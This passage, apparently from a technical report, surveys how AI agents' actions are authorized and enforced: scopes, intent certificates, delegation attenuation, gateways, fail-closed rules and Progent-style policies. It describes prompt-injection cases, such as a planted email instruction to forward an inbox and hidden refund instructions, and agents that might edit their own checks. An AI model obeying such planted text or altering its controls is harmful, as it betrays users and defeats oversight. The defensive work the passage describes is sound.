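Most websites now handle delegation with OAuth, the protocol behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your account. OAuth calls its permissions scopes, and each one usually names a type of operation. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can offer the agent permission to make transfers, but that permission doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. Finer scopes would help only a little, because the possible combinations of amount and recipient are endless, and a scope written beforehand can't express a value that isn't known yet, such as "a quarter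 of my balance".

### Matching tasks to tools

A model can narrow a grant automatically by comparing the user's request with the tools the agent applies for. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues tested this at Cisco in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025). A trusted proxy sits between the user and the agent and records the original request. When the agent applies for access to a tool, the proxy forwards the application and the original request to an authorization server. The server's language model uses the request and the tool's name and description to judge whether the task needs the tool. If it does, the server issues a token for that tool. An agent that applies for extra tools, by mistake or because an attacker has misled it, should not receive tokens for them.

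To test the matcher, the researchers took tools from 12 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A model wrote tasks that each needed one, two or three of the tools but didn't name them. The researchers then mixed correct applications with incorrect ones, most of which were for another tool on the same server.

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Needed tools approved | Approvals that were correct |
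|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 81% |

As tasks required more tools, the matcher's main fault was refusing ones the agent needed. If its errors were independent, an agent that needed three tools would get all three in only 0.57³, or about 19%, of tasks. El Helou and colleagues report a similar result for the combined decisions, with a false negative rate of 0.78 on three-tool tasks. They also tried comparing each tool's description with a model's description of the ideal tool. That method approved hardly any wrong tools, but it refused 45% of the right ones even when the task needed only one.

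The researchers also tested the matcher on a public dataset whose tasks often read like lists of steps. It was somewhat less accurate there than on their own tasks when a task needed one or two tools (90% and 82%), but more accurate when a task needed three (82%). On the three-tool tasks, it approved 86% of the needed tools, compared with 57% on the researchers' own. Spelling out the steps of a longer task should therefore help an automatic grant fit it. All these figures come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Even with a better model, though, this design decides only which tools to grant. It could give the support agent the refund function, but it would not set the $50 cap.

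### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, try to derive amounts and objects as well. They place a gateway server between the agent and the application. It turns each request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the types of action the request allows and rules out, the records it concerns, the largest permitted effect, how confident the classifier was, and when the certificate expires. The certificate also identifies the user and session, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. The gateway derives it only from the user's message. Attachments, web pages and tool results may inform the agent's plan, but they cannot add to the certificate.

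The gateway first uses the certificate to hide tools that the request doesn't justify, then checks every call the agent proposes. A call can proceed only if

allowed by standing policy ∧ certificate valid ∧ call consistent with certificate.

If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a call with the amount 2350 fails the consistency test. Depending on the risk and the classifier's confidence, the gateway may save a call that passes as a draft or ask for confirmation instead of running it immediately. When a request has several stages, such as finding duplicate records and then deleting the one the user picks, the gateway issues a certificate for the search and, once the user has chosen, another for the deletion.

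Since standing policy is one of the three conditions, a faulty certificate can never give the agent more authority than the administrator already allowed. But it can fail to narrow that authority to what the user asked for, and in tests it often did. Three open-weight models classified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases but identified the exact records and limits in only 18% to 58%.

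Zhu and Wang then ran the whole system 306 times on synthetic tasks. In 198 runs the task was ambiguous or included an attack, and the gateway accepted 40 drafts that the request did not justify. In 24 of those drafts, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate set no limit or too loose a limit. No unsafe action took effect, but none of the 108 legitimate tasks finished without review. A third of them became drafts for a person to approve, and most of the rest failed because the agent's call was malformed. Because the system completed no legitimate task unaided, these runs give little evidence that it can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. In a separate scripted test, the existing controls stopped every unsafe execution even without certificates.

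The researchers also rescored the recorded runs under stricter rules for limits. These rules would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the share of legitimate tasks that reached even a draft from 33% to 14%. The researchers wrote them after seeing the failures, so the rules might do worse on new tasks.

### When the request is exact

Sharma and colleagues report much better results with a system called PAuth. The user's request goes to every server involved, and each server uses a language model once to translate it into a formula for the call it expects. If a user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, Chase's server expects a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 goes through, but the user is asked about a payment of $101.

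PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the team's own benchmark and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed a value, swapped a tool or skipped a condition. But the design assumes that the request is unambiguous, that users read it carefully before submitting it, and that each server's model translates it correctly. Servers also have to support the scheme, and a bank has no pressing reason to add support until others do. The result is good evidence that software can enforce an exact request, but not that it can interpret a vague phrase such as "old promotions".

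For vague requests, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent restate its interpretation and ask the user to confirm it. Emily would then confirm "delete promotions received more than a year ago" once, before the run, instead of approving hundreds of deletions, though she could still confirm it without reading it. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify in detail how to check an action against a recorded intent, but they state that this check cannot establish whether the record matches what the person meant.

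### Too narrow and too wide

If the derived grant is too narrow, the task stalls or the agent asks for more. The user notices at once, so this error is easier to correct than an overly broad grant, but it can still cause harm. In AuthorizationBench, one source of pressure was a proper procedure that took more steps than a shortcut, and an agent whose grant lacks a tool it needs may face similar pressure. Users who meet too many refusals may also turn the restriction off, or give the agent everything so that it stops asking.

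When a grant is too wide, the task still finishes, and the extra authority goes unnoticed until an agent uses it. An organisation that adjusts its grants in response to complaints will therefore tend to widen them over time, because people complain only about grants that are too narrow.

This evidence supports having a person write a standing grant for each job, as the shop does, and letting a model narrow it for each request. The model's errors can then make the agent less useful, but they can't give it more authority than a person has already judged acceptable. Without the standing grant, the model could misread a single sentence and give the agent full access to an account.

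### The agent's own identity

An agent gets its authority through a credential, and the quickest way to supply one is to lend it a person's login. Suppose the shop gives its agent the account of Dana, a support worker. The agent can now do everything Dana can. Dana's name appears beside every refund in the logs, so nobody can tell later whether Dana or the agent paid it. The shop also cannot cut the agent off without locking Dana out.

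Giving the agent its own account solves these problems but can create another, since an account that serves every customer may have access to every customer's orders. OWASP therefore advises developers to carry out each action in the context of the user it serves, with the least privilege the action needs. The agent can do this from its own account if each request identifies both the agent and the person the request concerns. OpenFGA's *task based authorization*, guidance for an open-source authorization system, treats the task itself as a principal and requires two checks, one on the user's access and one on the task's permission. In the shop, the software would confirm that the order belongs to the customer in the ticket and, separately, that the agent's task includes refunds.

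The credential is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. To limit the damage if it leaks, the shop can make the token narrow and short-lived, for example valid only at the payment service, only for refunds, and only for five minutes. The harness fetches a new one whenever it needs to, as long as the eight-hour grant is in force. A thief can use a stolen token for at most five minutes, and if the shop withdraws the grant, the agent's access ends when its current token expires.

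The other precaution is to keep the token out of the model's input, because anything the model reads may turn up in a message to a customer. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out approved operations for the agent. In one, the approval applies to an exact description of the operation, and the intermediary performs only an operation that matches it. This suits the supervisor's approvals, because if she agrees to an $80 refund, the agent needs authority for that refund, not for any refund up to $80. Wu and colleagues add that such a grant should work only once. They tested a prototype in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial.

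The shop also needs a record of who delegated what to whom, with what limits and until when. *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), a proposal before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, divides this record according to who needs it. The token carries the full list of delegates, which every service can use when deciding on a request. The history of what the agents produced stays in an outside registry for auditors, and the token holds only a short cryptographic fingerprint of that history.

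### Chains of delegates

Agents often pass part of a job to other agents. The rule for such chains is attenuation, meaning that delegated authority may shrink at each step but never grow. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the unexpired authority at every step of its chain. For grants *G*₁ to *G*ₙ at time *t*, that is

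*E*(*t*) = *G*₁(*t*) ∩ *G*₂(*t*) ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ(*t*),

where an expired grant counts as empty. It would be a serious mistake to leave an expired grant out of the calculation instead, because the sub-agent would then gain authority when its delegator's ran out.

Suppose the shop's supervisor starts the support agent at 9:00. At 16:45 the agent creates a sub-agent to handle a refund and writes it a broader grant than the refund requires.

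| | Supervisor | Support agent | Sub-agent, as written | Sub-agent, in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund per order | $200 | $50 | $80 | $50 |
| Customers | Any | The one in the open ticket | Any | The one in the open ticket |
| Messages | To any customer | To the customer in the ticket | None | None |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 17:00 | 17:45 | 17:00 |

The generous figures have no effect, because the support agent cannot pass on authority it doesn't have. The sub-agent also cannot send messages, although both of its superiors can, because its own grant doesn't include that permission.

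The daily total needs separate treatment because each refund uses up part of it. If the support agent creates three sub-agents and each inherits a limit of $500, together they can refund $1,500 without any of them breaking the rule. All the agents in the chain therefore have to count their refunds against the same $500.

The idea comes from object capabilities in operating-systems research. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The holder can derive a weaker capability from it to pass on, but not a stronger one. Tallam regards macaroons as the closest ancestor of his design. A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, that nobody can remove.

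Cryptography enforces this. The payment service has a secret key *k* and computes a signature for a new token, *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier), where HMAC is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. To add the caveat *c*₁, "refunds up to $50", the holder computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) and passes on the token with *s*₁ in place of *s*₀. The sub-agent cannot recover *s*₀ from *s*₁, so it cannot remove the caveat, but it can add "order 1182 only" in the same way. When the token comes back, the service can use *k* to recompute the whole series of signatures. The support agent can therefore narrow the authority it passes on without contacting the payment service. The service still has to check each caveat, and it has to keep track of the daily total if a caveat limits it.

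Some restrictions concern combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action, *D* the permitted classes of data and *X* a set of pairs of actions that the agent must not combine. Delegation joins two scopes as follows:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

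A sub-agent has only the permissions granted at every level above it, and it must obey every prohibition set at any of those levels. If the supervisor forbids any agent to both read staff notes and send mail in the same session, the ban applies to every sub-agent. How well this works depends on how finely the shop divides its types of action. If "send mail" covers both a reply to a customer and a note to the supervisor, the ban blocks both.

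To apply attenuation, software must be able to tell which of two scopes is narrower. This is simple for amounts and times, but less obvious for groups such as "customers in the EU" and "customers with a complaint". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that each field of work has to supply its own ordering of scopes. The paper's model can also attach a condition, such as a region, to a delegation, and it can follow existing structures, so that authority over a folder can pass down to the files inside it.

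The rule sets only a maximum, so an agent that gives every sub-agent all of its own authority still complies. Someone has to choose a smaller grant, and that is often the delegating model. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to make this choice. In a case study about a disputed boundary, the model assigned satellite images, survey measurements and a legal definition to three sub-agents. It gave each one narrower access to tools and files than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. This is a single illustrative case, but it suggests that training can improve how well a model chooses narrow grants.

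### Which confused deputies remain

Tallam argues that the intersection rule prevents confused deputies like Hardy's compiler. The claim holds for requests that need more authority than the chain contains. If a customer persuades the support agent to refund a stranger's order, the payment service refuses because the grant covers only the customer in the open ticket. If the support agent asks an accounting agent with broader permissions to pay $300, the request still fails because its chain includes the support agent's $50 limit.

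Surapani and colleagues note that delegation often branches and merges. An accounting agent that serves both the support desk and the finance director holds authority from each. If it pools that authority, a request from the support desk can draw on the director's. The software therefore has to calculate the intersection for the delegation chain behind each request, not for the agent as a whole.

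The rule does not stop misuse that fits inside the grant. A customer may falsely claim that a parcel never arrived and collect $50. Text hidden in a complaint may instruct the agent to approve a refund, which the payment service will accept because the amount and the order are both permitted. The agent may also send the right customer the wrong content, such as another buyer's address copied from an earlier ticket. Every link in the chain allows these actions, but the reason for the action or the information in it is wrong.

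Catching these cases requires a record of where the information behind an action came from. Surapani and colleagues keep this separate from the record of who delegated what, and would have the decision point check both. A customer's message is good evidence of what the customer wants, but it cannot authorize a payment. The shop can apply that distinction to planted instructions, but not to detect an ordinary lie about a parcel. It depends on its $50 and $500 limits and on somebody reviewing the refunds to deal with lies.

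### Where the standards stand

No settled standard yet covers all of this. According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP's authorization specification, which builds on OAuth 2.1, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol both standardise how the parties identify themselves but offer only coarse scopes. A shop can use them to establish that a request comes from its support agent, but it needs something else to express a limit such as "$50 per order".

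Several Internet-Drafts address the gap. Anyone may submit these working documents to the IETF, so they don't carry its endorsement, and they lapse after six months unless renewed. One of them, *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (February 2026), aims to give agents a verifiable identity, tie their tokens to particular tasks and declared purposes, and make delegation auditable. It argues that these changes are needed because existing scopes cannot express what agents require, since agents act often and may do so with nobody present to approve.

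IETF's *OAuth Mission* (July 2026) makes the approved task an object with its own record and lifetime. OAuth has tokens to express authority but no such object for the task they serve. With one, a server could issue tokens under the task, trace them back to it and stop issuing them when it ends.

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more general. Cuneo and colleagues describe it as organising the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), with a companion playbook of suggested actions from which organisations select. This guidance can help an organisation decide who should own the grant, but it does not specify a token format.

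The July draft states that task-bound tokens are sufficient for low-risk work with short lifetimes and narrow authority. It adds that these tokens do not evaluate individual actions, and that an agent that takes consequential actions on its own needs a further layer of enforcement while it runs. The support agent needs that layer because it pays out money.

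## Placing the check so that every action passes through it

The decision point and the enforcement point of a control plane can run on different machines. Suppose the support agent has read a complaint about order 1182 and its model outputs `refund(order=1182, amount=35)`. The harness sends the call to the enforcement point, a gateway in front of the payment service. The gateway doesn't hold the shop's rules, so it forwards the call to the decision point with the agent's identity and the ticket number. The decision point looks up the grant and confirms that order 1182 belongs to the customer in the ticket. It then reads the payment records, which show no earlier refund on this order and $425 in refunds so far today. A further $35 keeps both totals within their limits, so the decision point returns "allow". The gateway adds the credential for the payment service, which the agent never holds,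 and sends the request. If the order had belonged to somebody else, the gateway would have returned a refusal to the harness without contacting the payment service.

This division lets the shop keep its rules in one place and stop actions in several places. The mail server, for example, can hold outgoing messages and query the same decision point. To lower its refund cap, the shop changes one record, and the new cap applies from the next request. However, every action has to wait for an extra exchange of messages, and all the shop's agents depend on one service.

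### The five-plane architecture

Tallam applies the same division to a whole company. In the five-plane architecture, a "reasoning plane" decides on each action using the chain of delegation, the agent's plan and the session history. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) enforce the decision with equipment that most companies already own.

For the refund, the network plane would open a connection only to the payment service, and the identity plane would issue a short-lived token for refunds. The endpoint plane would confirm that the agent is running on an approved machine, and the data plane would limit the agent's lookups to this customer's orders. Each plane reports whether it succeeded, and a single record contains these reports and the original ruling.

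Tallam argues for a single ruling because systems that decide separately each have too little information. An agent might read a confidential document, summarise it and mail the summary to an outsider. The document store and the mail server may each reasonably allow its part, because neither has a record of the other's. But a mistake in a single ruling reaches every plane at once. The architecture limits this somewhat, because an action stops if a plane's own constraints conflict with its instructions. The payment service should therefore keep its existing access rules.

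Speed is a harder problem because some checks are slow. A prototype of the decision engine rules in a few microseconds, but Tallam puts identity checks at tens of milliseconds and fine-grained classification of data at up to several seconds. Policy therefore determines which planes must confirm an action before it goes ahead and which may confirm it afterwards, with the action rolled back if a later check fails. A rollback can restore an edited order record but can't recall an email, so the shop should wait for every plane to confirm before it sends one. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents, and argues for its guarantees without formally proving them.

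### Five places to stop an action

A deployer with one agent has the simpler choice of where to put an enforcement point between the model's output and its effect.

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Each tool call, its arguments and the conversation | What a program does once the agent has started it | Little delay, but separate work for every harness |
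| Tool gateway | Every call sent through it, from any harness | Local files, and calls that go directly to a service | An extra network step and another service to maintain |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and connections, whichever tool used them | What an action means, such as the amount of a refund | Set-up for each job and some slowdown |
| Network exit | Destination and volume, and contents if it decrypts them | Damage to local files, and the purpose of encrypted requests | Little delay for simple rules, more for decryption |
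| Target service | The exact record and its current state | The agent's instructions and what it did elsewhere | Changes to every service, if its owner allows them |

The harness has the most information about the task but the least about an action's effects. It can connect a refund to the complaint behind it. However, if the agent runs a script called `tidy.sh`, the harness receives only the command, not a list of the files the script changes. A sandbox can detect every file change but can't connect any of them to a complaint. The payment service has the most reliable figures for the order and the day's total, and every refund has to reach it. But it receives only the fields in the request, so it can't apply the rule about the open ticket unless the request includes the ticket number and the service can look it up.

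The overhead of isolation seems bearable. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes IsolateGPT, which separates an agent system's apps from one another and added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the agent's last state and can restore the earlier state within milliseconds. This makes local mistakes quick to undo, but it cannot reverse a payment that has already been sent.

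If the shop runs its own payment service, it can enforce its caps there. If it uses an outside card processor that has no access to the shop's grants, the last place it can check the cap is a gateway that holds the processor's credential. The sandbox and the network exit then limit what the agent can do if it makes a mistake that doesn't pass through the gateway.

### Tools that can do almost anything

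A check based only on tool names works as long as each tool has one kind of effect. A rule can forbid `delete_message` because it always deletes a message, but a rule that allows `run_command` to list a folder also allows it to erase a database. Checking the command's text helps only in part, because if the command starts a script, its effect depends on the script's contents and the files it finds when it runs.

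Browser tools have the same problem. Depending on the page, `click(x=412, y=230)` might open an order or confirm a purchase. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests that clicks cause instead of the clicks, since any change to a site's records has to reach the site as a request. Someone still has to work out which requests amount to a purchase on each site.

Approval rules can fail in a similar way. In Tallam's example, a rule requires approval to send external email, but an agent may achieve the same result through an action the rule doesn't name. Tallam would instead require a person's approval for any action that needs the authority to contact outsiders. For an agent with a command line, enforcement then has to happen close to the effect, in the sandbox for files, at the network exit for connections and in the target service for records.

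Broad tools also lead deployers to choose all-or-nothing settings. According to Rashidi, the developers of a file system called YoloFS reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and a workflow that kept stopping for approval. YoloFS instead stages the agent's changes before they become final and keeps snapshots so users can correct mistakes.

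### No way around the check, and no way to change it

An enforcement point gives little protection if the agent has another route to the same effect. The surest way to close the other routes is to control the credential. If the payment service accepts refund requests only with the gateway's credential, an agent with a command line and an open network connection still can't issue a refund without going through the gateway. A deployer therefore has to list the agent's tools and every credential it can reach, including saved logins and keys in configuration files.

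The agent must also be unable to alter the check, which includes the rules, the grants, the software that evaluates them and the records it relies on. This is easy to overlook with coding agents, because their job is to edit files and the rules may well be files in the same project. The shop should run the control plane under an account that the agent can't use, and have a person approve changes to the rules.

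Both conditions are the modern form of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and both depend on how the system is installed. Wu and colleagues state that their specification cannot establish either, so a deployment still needs inspection even when the vendor claims to follow a standard.

### When the decision service fails

The enforcement point also needs a rule for what to do when it receives no decision. A decision service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During those minutes, the enforcement point can either refuse every action (failing closed) or allow every action (failing open).

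If it refuses, the support agent stops paying refunds, customers wait and staff have to take over. If it continues, nothing applies the $50 and $500 caps for 43 minutes. Worse, an attacker or a malfunctioning agent that sends thousands of requests could then overload the decision service and remove the checks on every agent that depends on it.

For an agent that moves money, refusal is the better default when the check fails, because staff can pay a late refund by hand, but an unchecked agent may lose as much as its credentials allow. Tallam makes refusal the default, as does Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, which documents a decision engine for agents. A failure of that engine results in a "deny" and leaves the request unchanged.

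The shop could make an exception for low-risk actions, such as letting the agent keep reading the open ticket under a stored copy of the rules. The copy would have to expire within a few minutes, because the shop may have withdrawn the grant since the copy was stored.

Blocking an agent's actions can do harm when the agent controls something that has to keep running. If an agent manages a building's cooling, blocking all its commands could be worse than accepting the next one. Wu and colleagues point to runtime assurance, a practice from safety-critical engineering. A trusted monitor watches an advanced controller and switches to a simpler, well-tested one when the advanced controller can no longer keep the system within safe limits. The building could fall back on an ordinary thermostat. They add that designers need to specify separately what this safe mode may do and when it takes over.

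### A balance that changes after the check

A ruling can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the action takes effect. After the refund on order 1182, the shop has refunded $460 and has $40 left for the day. Two copies of the support agent propose $35 refunds on different orders at nearly the same moment. The decision point checks the first request against the $40, then checks the second against the same $40 before the first payment goes through. It allows both, and once the payments succeed, the shop has refunded $530, which is $30 over its daily limit.

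Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A second check just before the payment would shorten the gap but not close it, because the balance could still change after that check. The payment system has to perform the check and the payment as one step.

Wu and colleagues' September 2026 specification, which they call an execution-boundary profile, sets out how to do this. In their example, a treasury team asks for a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice. Before the decision point considers the request, the agent's side must fill in every detail, in this case a transfer of 7,500 USDC to Alice on a named network, with a fee of at most 25. The decision point checks this exact transfer against the team's request and two layers of policy. It also checks for evidence that Alice is on an approved list, that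 the account has sufficient funds and that enough people have approved. Its ruling records the account's balance of 10,000 and the version of the ledger that showed it.

The ruling itself moves no money. A separate component uses it to issue a single-use grant, tied to a cryptographic fingerprint of the transfer. When the agent's side presents the grant, the interface in front of the account checks that the transfer, the policies, the evidence and the ledger version still match the ruling. It then marks the grant as used and makes the transfer together:

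⟨grant issued, *s*⟩ → ⟨grant used, Δ(*s*, *x*)⟩,

where *s* is the state of the account, *x* is the exact transfer and Δ(*s*, *x*) is the state after it. Nothing relevant to the ruling may change between the final check and the right-hand side. If another payment has reduced the balance, the ledger version no longer matches and the interface refuses. If the recipient has changed from Alice to Bob, the fingerprint doesn't match either. A database can meet the requirement with a transaction, or with an instruction to pay only if the ledger is still at the recorded version. Wu and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, with the idea of joining decision and effect in this way. Their own contribution is to specify what the ruling and the grant must contain.

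Their prototype gave the expected result in all 34 fixed test cases and in 15 further checks, including ones for altered rulings, changed policies and repeated use of a grant. In 100 races between using a grant and withdrawing it, no transfer took effect after a withdrawal. These results are useful evidence that software can follow the rules as written, but the prototype handles only one kind of transfer and keeps its grants in memory, where a single lock covers both the grant and a simulated effect.

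A shop and its card processor don't share such a lock. The processor would have to accept conditional payments, or the shop would have to reserve the money when it approves a refund. If the decision point deducts $35 from the remaining $40 when it approves the first request, the other request fails because only $5 is left. The shop returns the reserved amount if the payment doesn't go through. If the check and the effect can't be made a single step, the profile requires a refusal. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many outside services that agents use today.

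The strictness has another drawback. In the transfer example, any new ledger version invalidates the ruling, even if the only change was a deposit into the account. The agent then has to apply again, perhaps repeatedly if the account is busy.

A used grant also doesn't prove that the payment succeeded. If the connection drops after the processor accepts a refund, the harness may receive no reply. It cannot reuse the grant, but retrying with a new one could pay the customer twice. The shop should look up the refund in the processor's records before it approves another attempt.

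### Three lines of research on one boundary

Isolation, access control and the check-to-effect gap all concern the same boundary, but researchers mostly study them separately. Rashidi's July 2026 review sorts 39 papers on the security of the software around agents, especially coding agents, into 17 categories. Five of the papers deal mainly with isolation, six with access control and two with the gap.

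One safeguard can work while another fails. A sandbox may confine a program perfectly and still let through a refund that somebody approved based on an outdated balance. An access-control system may decide correctly on every call it receives, but a program outside the sandbox may reach the payment service without going through that system. PORTICO, one of the access-control systems in the review, withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. This prevents an agent from using the permission later, but it doesn't establish whether the balance changed during the subtask.

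Rashidi finds that researchers test isolation and access control against attackers but almost never compare the two on a shared benchmark. A deployer who can afford only one can't tell from this literature which would prevent more losses. Rashidi also notes that the enforcement mechanisms in the review all rely on the rules having been written correctly. None of the access-control papers addresses benign actions outside the scope of the task, such as the loss of Emily's promotions, although the review includes a paper that measures such actions.

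The counts may overstate the separation, because Rashidi assigned each paper to exactly one category. For example, one of the isolation papers describes a sandbox that also intercepts high-risk commands, which is a form of access control. Wu and colleagues' profile, which appeared two months after the review, connects the access decision to the effect but leaves isolation to the deployer.

### The Agent Control Standard

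A decision point needs a description of each proposed action, and every harness supplies this differently. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) defines a common format for these descriptions, so a company could use one set of rules with agents from several suppliers. Its launch announcement in May 2026 listed two people from Zenity as coordinators. On 2 September, OWASP announced that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation.

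The Agent Control Standard is built on hooks, which are points in an agent's run where the harness pauses and describes what is about to happen, or has just happened, to outside software called a Guardian Agent. The Guardian decides how to rule, and the harness enforces the ruling. At launch, the standard had three parts. Instrument covers the hooks and rulings, Trace covers logs that existing monitoring tools can read, and Inspect covers an inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources.

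The proposed text for version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks and requires six of them. The required hooks cover the start and end of a session, the message or event that triggers the agent, a request to use a tool, the tool's result and the agent's response. The proposed text also adds "ask" and "defer" to the three rulings in the launch announcement (allow, deny and modify). Every request carries a unique number and a timestamp so that the Guardian can reject repeats. Each session also has a running fingerprint of its steps, which would reveal later changes to the record.

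Everything else is in optional profiles. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, written by a company that works on the standard, explains that a single coding tool could adopt only the mandatory core. That makes the standard easier to adopt, but the core leaves out some protections that the shop would want. It doesn't require cryptographic signatures, and it only recommends that the fingerprint cover the contents of each request, so a compliant log might prove that the agent requested a refund but not the amount. And because the hooks run in the harness, they share its inability to monitor what a script does after it starts.

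OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes controls that work across frameworks and take effect while the agent runs, but the software lags well behind the specification. The standard's undated roadmap assigns only documents and definitions to version 0.1, and working hooks and a sample Guardian to version 1. Support for "deny" and "modify" in the MCP and Agent-to-Agent protocols comes in version 3, together with a sample agent that can carry out those rulings. The project may have changed this order since, but a buyer should ask a supplier that claims to support the standard whether its product can already stop an action.

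### What deployed platforms document

Some developers already provide ways to stop an agent's actions from outside the model. Microsoft released its *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project with the same initials, as a module of its Agent Governance Toolkit. Developers write a file that states where, when and how the system applies their policies, and can use it with different agent frameworks. The specification's engine makes each decision, and a host layer called Agent OS enforces it.

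Microsoft's engine keeps no memory between decisions. The host sends it a complete description of the situation each time, and the same input always produces the same decision, so an auditor can reproduce a disputed one. Tallam argues against this design because many decisions about agents depend on what happened earlier in the session, and sending the whole history each time is slow and prone to error. Part of the disagreement is about where to keep the history, which Microsoft's engine leaves to the host. If the host omits an earlier refund, the engine will apply the daily refund cap to the wrong total.

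Several coding agents let an outside program block a shell command before it runs. Apache Magpie documents a guard that does this in Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi, Goose, Kiro CLI and Antigravity. In most of them the guard uses a hook that fires before the tool runs, but in OpenCode and Pi it runs as a plugin or extension. In Antigravity, one entry in the user's settings covers every project on the machine, so the deployer has to deny the agent access to that settings file.

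Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also puts the check in the harness. A developer's handler can let an operation proceed, deny it, return advice so that the model tries again, pause for a person's approval or change the content before the operation continues. Developers need to write code only for the events they care about. All other events proceed by default, so any event a developer forgets goes through unchecked.

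## Deciding each action

Wherever an enforcement point sits, it needs a ruling on each proposed action. The decision point computes that ruling from what it can find out:

*d* = *f*(*p*, *a*, *v*, *o*, *h*).

Here *p* is the agent and the principals it acts for, *a* is the type of action, *v* is its arguments, *o* is the object it affects, and *h* is the history of the session. For `refund(order=1182, amount=35)`, *p* is the support agent acting for the shop, *a* is a refund, *v* is $35, *o* is order 1182 with its customer and price, and *h* is everything the agent has already read, paid and sent. The decision *d* is usually "allow" or "deny".

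Tallam would also give the decision point the agent's plan. If the agent planned to read a confidential file and mail it to an outsider, the decision point could reject the plan before the agent opened the file. But few harnesses expose a plan in a form other software can inspect, and an agent may depart from its stated plan.

Many rule systems instead leave out the history, *h*. Rules that ignore it are easier to write and test because their results don't depend on what happened earlier in the session.

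### Rules about one action

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a language for such rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that meet them. In their notation, the shop's refund rule would look roughly like this:

allow refund when { amount ≤ 50 }, fallback return "Refunds above $50 need approval".

When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with the forbidding ones. If the arguments meet the conditions of a forbidding rule, Progent blocks the call. Otherwise, it allows the call only if the arguments meet the conditions of an allowing rule. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an error message to the model, but the fallback can also be set to end the run or ask the user.

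A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, Progent blocks the call because no rule in the policy allows sending email.

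The planted text could also mislead the model that writes the policy, so Progent compares each proposed policy *P*′ with the current policy *P*. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that *P* allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the change only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The sets are too large to list, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. For example, if *P*′ raises the refund limit from $50 to $60, a $55 refund is such a call. Lowering the limit to $40 would allow no new calls.

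An organisation can also add fixed rules that override any rules the model writes. This suits the shop, which can keep its standing grant and let the model narrow it for each ticket. The shop should write its fixed limits as prohibitions ("forbid refunds above $50"), because an explicit permission in the fixed rules would also override a narrower rule from the model.

### How well Progent's rules worked

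Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies. To simulate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically.

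| Benchmark | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

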